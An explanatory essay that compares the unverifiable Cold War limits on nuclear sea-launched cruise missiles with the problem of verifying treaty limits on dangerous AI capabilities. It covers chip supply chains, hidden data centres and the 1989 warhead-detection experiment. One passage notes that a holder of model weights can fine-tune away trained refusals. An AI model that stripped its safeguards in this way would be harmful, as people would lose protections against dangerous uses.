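# What Unverifiable Cruise Missiles Teach About Verifying AI Models

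## Identical missiles, identical files: the two verification problems

A sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM) is a small pilotless jet that carries a nuclear or conventional warhead from a ship or submarine to its target. During the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut their long-range nuclear forces. Soviet negotiators wanted it to limit nuclear SLCMs too. American negotiators refused, chiefly because they saw no acceptable way to check such a limit. The nuclear and conventional versions looked alike, and a navy could easily hide either. The two governments signed START in 1991 and left these missiles out of it.

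International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Suppose two governments agree not to build AI models that can help someone design a pathogen. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden models from permitted ones, and nothing on the outside of a model shows which is which. But inspectors could settle the question for a missile by opening it, because a nuclear warhead is a physical object that the missile either contains or does not at any given moment. Getting a complete copy of an AI model would be only a first step, because what the model can do depends on how a user prompts it, which tools it can operate, how much computing time it gets and what further training somebody gives it.

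### The Tomahawk family

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions, studied sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) at the request of two congressional committees. OTA's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) defines a cruise missile broadly, as an unmanned aerodynamic vehicle with some form of jet engine. Wings hold it up for most of its flight, whereas a ballistic missile burns its rockets for a few minutes and then coasts. The warhead and guidance system are usually in the front, the fuel in the middle and the engine at the back. Long-range types have small, efficient turbofan engines and fly at roughly the speed of an airliner, staying close to the ground to avoid radar.

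The American example is the Tomahawk, which the US Navy declared ready for service in March 1983. By the end of the decade the Navy had four variants. The figures below come from the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, whose compiler warns that published numbers vary slightly.

| Variant | Purpose | Warhead | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLAM-N | Land attack, nuclear | Thermonuclear, 5 to 200 kilotons | 2,500 km |
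| TLAM-C | Land attack, conventional | 450 kg of high explosive in one charge | 1,250 km |
| TLAM-D | Land attack, conventional | 166 small bomblets | 870 km |
| TASM | Anti-ship, conventional | 450 kg of high explosive in one charge | 460 km |

All four variants are 53 centimetres across and 5.56 metres long without the booster rocket that launches them, and their weights differ by at most about 130 kilograms. They differ mostly in the nose. The nuclear missile navigates by matching the terrain below against a stored map, with a typical error of about 80 metres, which is close enough for a thermonuclear warhead. A conventional warhead has to land closer to its target, so the two conventional land-attack variants also carry a camera that compares the ground with stored pictures and reduces the error to about 10 metres. The anti-ship variant has a radar seeker instead, since there is no terrain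 to match at sea.

An observer can't tell a missile's range from the outside either. A smaller warhead leaves more room for fuel inside the same shell, and OTA expected a planned lighter conventional warhead to increase the missile's range by about 50 percent. An observer on the dock would rarely see the missile itself, because Tomahawks arrive at a ship or submarine with the missile and booster already sealed inside a canister or capsule that also serves as packaging for transport and storage.

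The missiles were cheap by the standards of strategic weapons. OTA estimated that in the early 1990s a replacement cost about $1.3 million on average across the four variants, and that a nuclear Tomahawk cost about $1 million to produce without its warhead. At that price either side could in principle have built thousands, although it would also have needed spare ships and launchers for them.

Most Soviet SLCMs were anti-ship weapons with ranges below 600 kilometres. Analysts judged many of them, including the large SS-N-12 and SS-N-19, to be dual-capable, meaning that the same missile could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Converting a conventional Tomahawk into a nuclear one would have required factory rework, because its designers had made no provision for swapping warheads. OTA thought covert conversion would be especially simple on the Soviet anti-ship missiles. The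 one long-range Soviet land-attack SLCM, the SS-N-21, posed less of a problem because, as of 1991, it existed only in a nuclear version. Inspectors would have needed to know which variant of Tomahawk had left the factory, but for Soviet anti-ship missiles they would have needed to know which warhead each one was carrying at the time of inspection.

### From SALT II to the end of New START

Limits on these weapons were proposed before the Tomahawk entered service. On 18 June 1979, President Jimmy Carter and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear forces. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* covers its history. In a protocol to the treaty, published by the U.S. State Department, each side promised not to deploy sea-launched or ground-launched cruise missiles "capable of a range in excess of 600 kilometers". The protocol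 was due to expire in December 1981. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty in January 1980, and neither country ratified it, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both kept to its terms until 1986. By then the protocol's expiry date had long passed and Tomahawks were at sea.

In December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, but did not cover missiles on ships.

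Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991. The treaty capped each side at 6,000 "accountable" warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. Nuclear SLCMs were subject only to a separate, politically binding ceiling of 880 for each side, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would take nuclear SLCMs off their ships and submarines. The announcements came within about a week of each other, in September and October, and neither provided for inspection.

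START took effect in December 1994 and expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits informally, and that the two countries now had no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons. Talks on a replacement had not begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

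Nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) may be coming back. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* lists the Tomahawk's nuclear variant as retired, but the Navy has been developing a new nuclear SLCM since 2018.

### Monitoring and verification

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring from verification, though most people use the words interchangeably. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data that bear on an obligation. Satellites and inspectors do this work. Verification is the judgment by political leaders of whether a party is meeting that obligation. Under the bilateral treaties, an inspection team could report an "ambiguity" but could not declare a "violation", partly because that judgment might depend on information the team had never seen.

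*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, describes a fuller scheme. It starts with the treaty's language, which sets out what each side may and may not do. Each side then monitors the other through national technical means, which are its own intelligence tools such as satellites and radars, and through any inspections the other has agreed to. Analysts sort and compare the results, and leaders evaluate them. If leaders suspect a breach, they must decide how to resolve it, by asking for an explanation, changing their own forces or, at the extreme, leaving the treaty.

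Suppose a treaty forbids nuclear SLCMs but allows conventional ones, and a satellite photographs a destroyer with launch tubes that can hold Tomahawks. The monitoring is good, but it gives leaders almost no basis for judging compliance, because the photograph would look the same whether the country was complying or cheating. Better photographs would not help. Leaders can judge compliance only if the property the treaty forbids leaves some trace that the monitoring can detect.

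The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard has never required certainty, and whether a treaty meets it depends partly on how much harm a few hidden items could do. In a warning that applies to any such regime, Ifft added that an inspecting body can know enough to say that a state is breaking the rules, but should be careful about certifying that a state is keeping them, because the relevant site may be the one that nobody visited.

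He also complained about the word "capability". Saying a country has the capability to make biological weapons sounds like an accusation, but it is true of every country with a developed pharmaceutical industry. The word is just as ambiguous in AI, and the rules that governments might write for AI models would depend on it.

### What a model is, and what its files show

The AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text with the next word (or piece of a word) hidden, compares the model's guess with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess. After a great many repetitions the model guesses well, and later rounds of training turn it into an assistant. The finished model is a set of files. Anyone who has them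 can copy them exactly and, with enough of the right computers, run the model.

Developers don't write a model's abilities in by hand, and they discover some of them by trying the model out. For example, Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, noted that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could find its way around a map and draw a picture using LaTeX, a typesetting language, although its developers hadn't trained it to do either.

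For the purposes of a treaty, a model's capability is what it can do when a competent person prompts it, gives it tools or trains it further. Elicitation means drawing out that capability to measure it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples, and it usually costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records. An army could fine-tune the same model for battlefield triage, which is one of Hickey's examples of how little separates civilian from military uses of these systems.

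An inspector cannot tell from the size or digital fingerprint of a weights file whether the model could help design a pathogen. The size indicates roughly how many weights the model has, and the fingerprint can establish whether the file is an exact copy of another. Nor can the inspector look up an entry for virology, because what the model has learned about viruses is spread over a vast number of weights, many of which also help answer questions about vaccines, cookery or tax law. Fine-tuning on dangerous material would typically change the numbers in the file somewhat but leave its length and format the same.

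Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to work backwards from the numbers to ideas that people can understand. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) judged that these methods were not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts across the field would accept. They pointed out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained people can check independently against objective standards, and they found no counterpart for AI that could catch harmful outcomes in advance.

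An analyst can estimate how much computing a data centre does from its size, power lines and cooling equipment, but working out what the computing is for is much harder. Hickey observed that computing power set aside for climate modelling could equally run simulations for military planners. He still considered computing power the most promising of the basic inputs to watch, ahead of data and algorithms.

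### An object and a disposition

Philosophers would call a capability a disposition, a property that shows only under certain conditions. Salt in a dry jar is soluble, but it dissolves only when somebody adds water. A warhead is simpler to look for because its several kilograms of uranium or plutonium are either in the missile or not.

For example, a tester checking whether a model can help with pathogens asks a direct question, and the model refuses or answers vaguely. The model may not know the answer, or its developer may have trained it to decline such requests, in which case someone who holds the weights may be able to train the refusals away. So the tester breaks the question into innocent-looking parts and gives the model longer to reason. Next the tester connects it to scientific databases and design software, or collects a hundred answers and has a biologist pick the best. Finally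 the tester fine-tunes it on specialist literature. Any of these steps may raise the score. A success at any point shows that the model has the capability. If every attempt fails, a rival with more money or a better idea might still do better. Hickey made the same point about states, arguing that they cannot be sure what an adversary's models could do in other settings or after fine-tuning on specific data.

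Missile negotiators faced a mild form of this problem. The 1979 protocol covered cruise missiles "capable of" flying more than 600 kilometres, and range is a disposition too. As OTA noted, a country can conceal how far its missile can go by flying it short in every test. But a missile can carry only so much fuel, so an engineer who knows its weight, engine and tank size can calculate a distance it will not exceed. No one can use a weights file to calculate a similar limit on the help an AI model could provide.

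## Why negotiators judged limits on nuclear cruise missiles unverifiable

Even if nuclear and conventional missiles look alike on the dock, inspectors might catch a cheater earlier, for instance at the factory or at the depot where technicians fit the warhead. OTA asked what a determined cheater could hide at each stage of a missile's life. It mainly considered a hypothetical treaty that banned nuclear SLCMs of every range but allowed conventional ones. Congress received the classified study in July 1991 and the public summary followed in 1992, so the work describes late Cold War practices.

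### From the factory to the launch tube

A cruise missile factory could look like any other light industry, and neither the parts nor the finished missile needed an unusually large lorry or railway wagon. Inspectors inside a declared plant would also have struggled to tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, because the airframes looked the same. A cheater could also bypass the plant by taking engines, guidance systems and perhaps warheads from nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), since START did not restrict ALCM production.

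Only a few sites attached nuclear warheads to airframes, so inspecting this step seemed promising, but a cheater could do the work at another military base or in a civilian factory. OTA saw little to discourage this beyond the risk of exposure, looser control over the warheads, and possibly a greater danger of accidents. The security measures that normally surround warheads might reveal a secret site, but OTA thought a determined government could conceal those too.

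A country could then store the finished missiles at a conventional missile plant, an undeclared military site or an ordinary industrial building. A treaty might let inspectors visit any suspicious building at short notice, but they would need at least several hours to get there, and their hosts could delay them by reporting a mechanical fault in the aircraft. That would leave enough time to move a small missile out of the building. Each government would probably also insist on the right to refuse some visits, to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. OTA thought such inspections had only a small chance of finding illegal production or storage. It pointed to Iraq, where United Nations inspectors had run into trouble after the 1991 Gulf War even though the country had been defeated and was threatened with reprisals.

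Flight tests revealed little to the other side. A country could fly a missile to its full range in a racetrack pattern over one site, choose an hour when no satellite was overhead, and test the engine indoors. Tests of permitted conventional missiles would also exercise much of the same equipment. Missiles under test radio performance data to the ground, and in START both sides had agreed not to deny each other these signals from ballistic missiles, but the United States did not want the same rule for cruise missiles.

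Loading a missile onto a ship took only a crane and could be done at a pier, a floating dock or a foreign port. Loading one onto a submarine would probably look like loading torpedoes. A ship in port could take missiles aboard within hours, though one at sea might not be available for days or weeks.

Once the ships had sailed, satellites could count the vessels and launchers able to fire sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs). This put a rough upper limit on how many illegal missiles could be ready to fire, but satellites could not show what was in the launchers. Inspectors on board could check, but a crew might hide missiles below deck. With missiles designed to allow it, the crew might also swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one after the inspectors left.

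OTA reached three conclusions about a regime that limited nuclear SLCMs and allowed conventional ones:

- It could not detect hidden stockpiles or small numbers of secretly deployed missiles, although it could force a cheater to move this work to clandestine sites.
- The United States could monitor the day-to-day deployment of SLCMs on ships at sea by combining several methods, possibly including inspections on board.
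- The United States would have great difficulty detecting preparations for illegal loading.

A country could therefore keep its ships free of nuclear SLCMs for years, pass every inspection, and then load missiles from a hidden stockpile during a crisis. Arms control specialists call this breakout.

How much this mattered depended on what a few dozen hidden missiles could do. Some analysts feared a surprise attack on American command posts and communications, launched from quiet submarines just before a much larger strike. Others doubted that anyone could coordinate it. A cruise missile fired from 500 miles away takes about an hour to arrive, while a submarine's ballistic missiles could strike from much farther away with 15 minutes' warning or less. OTA judged that no plausible monitoring regime could reliably detect small illegal deployments, and that a country worried about them should build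 a warning system instead of relying on a treaty.

### The missing choke point

A choke point is a facility or step that a cheater cannot easily bypass. For many ballistic missiles, it was the plant where workers joined the first-stage rocket motor to the upper stages. At Votkinsk, the Soviet Union assembled two similar missiles: the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the longer-range SS-25, which it allowed. Under the treaty, American inspectors kept a permanent post at the plant. Missiles came out in opaque canisters, and the inspectors X-rayed part of each one to look for small differences in length and diameter. The Soviet Union set up its own post in Magna, Utah, at a site that had made motors for a banned American missile.

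Inspection at Votkinsk worked because every missile of interest had to pass the inspectors and because the banned type differed measurably from the permitted one. Nuclear SLCMs also differed measurably from conventional ones, since radiation detectors can find the uranium or plutonium in a warhead. But OTA found no checkpoint that every SLCM would have to pass, because a determined cheater could avoid any test or facility between production and deployment.

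The missile's small size made verification harder, because inspectors looking for a small object have to search more places and see more that is unrelated to the treaty. The inspection post in Utah was outside a rocket motor plant, but to watch warheads being attached, Soviet inspectors would have needed access to the areas where the US Navy handled its other weapons. OTA expected this to disrupt more work and expose more secrets. Ground-launched cruise missiles had no choke point either, but the INF Treaty banned both the nuclear and conventional variants and their launchers, so a single missile of that type was evidence of a breach.

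### Secrecy at sea and the American lead

The US Navy also wanted to keep inspectors off its ships to preserve its policy of neither confirming nor denying that any particular vessel carried nuclear weapons. The policy let ships pass through waters that other governments had declared free of nuclear weapons, made port calls abroad easier and gave terrorists less information. A Soviet inspector who searched a destroyer and announced the result would have revealed whether that ship had nuclear weapons aboard.

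The policy also caused diplomatic problems. New Zealand barred American ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons and withdrew from a defence alliance with the United States, and some analysts thought Washington should drop the policy. President Bush's order of September 1991 to bring the Navy's tactical nuclear weapons ashore largely settled the argument. Once the Navy had done so, everyone knew that only the submarines carrying long-range ballistic missiles still had nuclear weapons on board.

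The order did not remove the Navy's other worry, which was that inspectors walking through a warship could learn where it was vulnerable, how its crew controlled damage and what mix of weapons it carried. On a submarine, they might also learn how its designers had made it quiet. Supporters of limits thought the Navy exaggerated, and noted that the United States had agreed in START to let Soviet inspectors count the warheads on submarine missiles, with covers to hide sensitive details. That is a fair reply about inspections in general, but those visits concerned one well-defined weapon on a small class of submarines. OTA counted 35 surface ships and about 55 submarines that could already launch Tomahawks, and the Navy planned to have 99 such surface ships and about 90 such submarines.

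According to RAND's *Cruise Missile Arms Control*, the ships, submarines and bombers that carry cruise missiles have many important roles, mostly unrelated to nuclear weapons, so any rule strict enough to constrain the nuclear missiles was likely to restrict their other uses too. A limit on launchers, for example, would also have limited the conventional missiles that the same tubes fired against aircraft and submarines. The RAND report treats this as a more fundamental obstacle than the similarity between the missile variants.

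The United States stood to lose more from such side effects. It had a conventional land-attack SLCM, which it used in the 1991 Gulf War, while the Soviet Union had none. American officials were adamant that a treaty must not affect this missile. The United States could also put nuclear Tomahawks on both surface ships and submarines, but the Soviet Union had deployed its equivalent on only a few submarines.

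That imbalance may help explain why Moscow pressed so hard for limits. OTA had no definitive explanation but offered several guesses. American SLCMs threatened to get past air defences that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on. The American lead in the underlying technology looked likely to grow. Soviet commanders also had difficulty tracking American submarines, so they may have feared an attack with little warning even from a slow missile. If these guesses are right, Moscow was asking the United States to give up an advantage and open its fleet to inspection to do so.

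### Was the obstacle technical or political?

Opponents of limits set a very high standard for verification. A contributor to the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Review* wrote that the American position in the late 1980s was to accept no limits without "air-tight verification provisions", and that such provisions were "virtually impossible of achievement". Both statements were probably accurate, and together they ruled out a treaty in advance.

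Robin Myers, a Navy lieutenant studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, disputed part of senior officers' case against limits. The officers argued that conventional weapons did not belong in a treaty on strategic arms. They also argued that nobody could estimate the Soviet stockpile of such small missiles with confidence, that inspectors could not tell the variants apart, and that a country could secretly convert conventional missiles into nuclear ones. Myers (1989) examined these three verification arguments in *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* and found no technological barriers as such. Myers concluded that whether an agreement counted as verifiable was ultimately a political decision, and advised the Navy to defend the missile on its military usefulness instead.

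That year, the physicists Lewis, Ride and Townsend (1989) also challenged the common view in *Dispelling myths about verification of sea-launched cruise missiles*, published in *Science*. They rejected the usual inference that because the missiles were small and easy to hide, limits on them were impossible to verify. They argued that producing and deploying nuclear SLCMs in secret would be harder than people assumed, and sketched a verification scheme for a total ban.

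This is a good objection to a list of evasion routes like the one above. Each route may be feasible alone, but a cheater has to use several in a row, keep everyone involved quiet, and end up with missiles reliable enough to be worth the risk. OTA acknowledged that analysts would disagree about how hard this would be, but it differed from the dissenters on small numbers of missiles. The dissenters' argument gives inspectors no way to rule out a few dozen missiles in a warehouse.

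The treatment of other weapons suggests that Myers was right about where the decision lay. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that American intelligence would have less than high confidence in monitoring several START provisions, including some on cruise missiles and the bombers that carried them. The administration still called the treaty as a whole effectively verifiable. One major reason was that officials thought Russia was neither able nor inclined to cheat. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union had collapsed by then and the bombers were easy to count. Even so, the administration had rejected limits on one kind of cruise missile because of uncertainty, then accepted uncertainty about another. OTA also recorded that some officials opposed any SLCM limits, so even a perfect detector would not have changed their minds.

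### Detection, disclosure and the dead zone

The Navy's two complaints conflicted, because inspectors had to see more to improve detection, and the more they saw, the more secrets they could learn. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) builds a general theory on this conflict. It compares 24 weapon technologies on two scales to explain why governments manage to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others.

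Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on what each additional unit costs. Inspectors must look closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, a close look is likely to reveal secrets beyond the scope of the agreement.

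| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Disclosure is the main problem: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection is the main problem: nuclear fuel production | Dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970 |

Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for warheads and spacecraft. The United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

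A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1970s, armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. Negotiations to ban anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might help to tell the uses apart but could reveal too much about American space systems.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the dead zone because they expect detection and disclosure problems to doom agreements there. Of the five cases in it, only the Biological Weapons Convention is an agreement, and it has serious verification problems. Only two cases fall into the most favourable cell, so the argument relies more on archival records of what negotiators said at the time than on the number of cases in each cell.

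Nuclear SLCMs belong in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone if distinguishability is measured between nuclear and conventional missiles, although their appendix places cruise missiles outside it. The appendix compares military technology with civilian technology. It rates cruise missiles as highly distinguishable because nothing in civilian life looks much like a cruise missile on a warship. It also rates them, like warships and aircraft, as highly integrated in the armed forces and not at all in the civilian economy. But the START negotiators were arguing about two military versions of one missile. The two were hard to tell apart, and the Navy's fears about its submarines show how much an inspection could have disclosed.

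Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to pose the same problem. Any sign of a system's military purpose is likely to lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments would resist because many other weapons and commercial products use the same methods. An agreement on dangerous capabilities would be even harder to verify, since a single model may have both permitted and forbidden uses. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what states do with such technologies rather than which ones they possess. They admit that other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

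### Chips as a choke point

Inspectors can start with the chips instead of the model. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

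Factories that make frontier AI chips are a better choke point than anything available for SLCMs. In one respect they are also better than the missile plant at Votkinsk, because a government could hide missile production by setting up another assembly plant. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and for some years to come, because it would have to be so large and complex. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre.

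Inspectors could not tell a chip for permitted work from a chip for forbidden work, the way the Americans at Votkinsk could tell an SS-25 from an SS-20. In a quick coding of technologies outside their main data set, Vaynman and Volpe rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as having low distinguishability and high integration, the same ratings as technologies in the dead zone. A chip registry avoids part of this problem because it only has to establish where the chips are. Inspectors would still have to check what each data centre was doing with them, inside some of the most commercially and militarily sensitive buildings in the world.

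The registry would also start late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. Smugglers leave few records, some chips may already be in military data centres, and a government that expected a ban could stockpile more before it took effect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

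### How small a data centre can hide

Finding chips already in use means finding the buildings that house them. Researchers measure these buildings in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. The estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026 rely mainly on cooling equipment, the feature that best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images.

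| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A power company can easily spot a constant load of 10 megawatts, although a factory or a cryptocurrency mine can produce one too. It can't distinguish a load of 0.1 megawatts from those of millions of ordinary business customers.

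Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. That threshold comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better than researchers using public images. But if an owner was hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

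The sea is one possible hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible under water, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult on the seabed, and the repair traffic might reveal the site. Repairs would be much easier in an old mine or an excavated cavern, and the owner could pass off the construction as mining, although the finished site might be easier to detect than one under water.

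These numbers are more encouraging than the ones for missiles. A warehouse could hold a militarily significant number of nuclear SLCMs, whereas secretly training a frontier model requires a site that others have a reasonable chance of finding. That advantage lasts only until training ends. According to Barnett, a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run a copy. The files of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore thinks other governments could never realistically verify that a developer had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A hidden copy is like OTA's hidden stockpile, except that its owner can duplicate it and run as many copies as the available chips allow.

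### Research that needs only eight chips

The site a cheater needs is also shrinking, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today could do the same job in the same time with 10,000 chips about two years from now at the slowest rate, or about seven months from now at the fastest. A treaty that relied on finding large data centres would also have to slow this research or keep lowering the computing threshold for its rules.

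The research is much harder to detect than the training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing went into developing each one. About half could have been developed on no more than eight H100 chips. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cited this result and described a cluster of that size as effectively undetectable. Scher knew of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

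Some improvements mattered much more than others, which a simple count misses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Both bring larger gains when a developer uses more computing power. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need enough chips to test its best ideas at scale. Inspectors could look for those chips, but only near the end of the project.

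A government needs time to respond to a breach, so it matters how close the violator is to finishing when the breach is detected. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier development while the supply of computing keeps growing. As the supply grows, a secret project can reach the level at which the leaders stopped more quickly, which leaves the other country less time between discovering the project and being overtaken. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable for just under 19 months.

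## Measuring the hidden property: radiation detectors and capability tests

After inspectors find a missile or a data centre, they still have to determine whether what is inside breaks the agreement. By 1989 physicists could detect a nuclear warhead from outside its launch tube by measuring the radiation it emits. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a test of what it can do. Such a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it can't rule one out the way radiation measurements and X-rays can rule out a warhead.

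### Why a warhead is detectable

A nuclear warhead contains kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, whose nuclei can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Both materials are radioactive, and when one of their nuclei decays, the nucleus left behind often releases excess energy as a gamma ray, a very energetic form of light. The gamma ray's energy depends on the kind of nucleus, so a detector that measures energy precisely enough can identify the material. Uranium-235 produces a strong signal at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy for single particles), and plutonium-239 produces signals at 375 and 414 keV.

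Weapon-grade plutonium also gives off neutrons, because a few percent of it is plutonium-240, and some plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons. In *Detecting nuclear warheads*, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated that gamma or neutron counters could detect ordinary unshielded weapons from tens of metres away. "Ordinary" here means containing kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium or of uranium-238, the common form of uranium.

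Someone who wants to hide a warhead can surround it with heavy metal to absorb its radiation. But the shielding, like uranium and plutonium, is very dense, and dense material stands out on an X-ray image, as Medalia explains in *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2009). Fetter and colleagues pointed out that high-energy X-rays of a missile canister would reveal either the core of the warhead or the shield that might conceal it. An inspector who finds neither can be confident that the canister holds no warhead.

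### The experiment on the *Slava*

These were calculations, and nobody outside the two governments had checked them against a real warhead. At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to run joint experiments on verifying SLCM limits, but had not run any. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) describes how he arranged one privately as a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. His partner was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Gorbachev. Soviet scientists disagreed about what detectors could do, and one institute director had claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away. The head of a Soviet weapons laboratory later said that he had strenuously objected to providing a warhead, but Gorbachev had ordered the military to do so.

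The American government opposed the experiment too. Cochran writes in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* that the Navy feared it would set a precedent for letting Soviet inspectors aboard its ships.

On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta. It had launch tubes for 16 SS-N-12 anti-ship missiles, and the Soviet Navy had emptied all but one, a forward tube on the starboard side that held a nuclear missile. The Soviets told the American team which tube it was and said there were no other nuclear weapons on board. The Americans put a germanium detector on top of the tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. They had permission to record for ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. By adding set-up and calibration runs beforehand, they got about 24 minutes of data.

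*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the detector counted 393 gamma rays a second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the open deck about 30 metres away. The gamma-ray energies clearly matched uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

Counting gamma rays without measuring their energies would have been a poor way to search the ship. Steel and other materials aboard are slightly radioactive, and the team estimated that this background varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres. A search by total count would therefore have worked only within 2 to 5 metres of the warhead, and neither a larger detector nor a longer count would have improved on that. Measuring the energies avoided most of this problem. It also ruled out false alarms from other radioactive objects that a warship might carry, such as depleted-uranium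 bullets. The team estimated how far away a ten-minute measurement could still have identified each material:

| Position of the detector | Uranium-235 | Plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the warhead | 4 metres | 4 metres |
| Beside the launch tube | 1.5 metres | 3 metres |
| In front of the tube's lid | 6 metres | 12 metres |

Soviet scientists from the Kurchatov Institute measured from farther away, flying two helicopters with large neutron detectors past the ship, one at about 30 metres and the other at about 76. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones along its length and set an alarm threshold for each that chance fluctuations in the background would rarely exceed. The zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background on the closer pass, against a threshold of 2.5, and 2.9 on the farther pass, against a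 threshold of 2.7.

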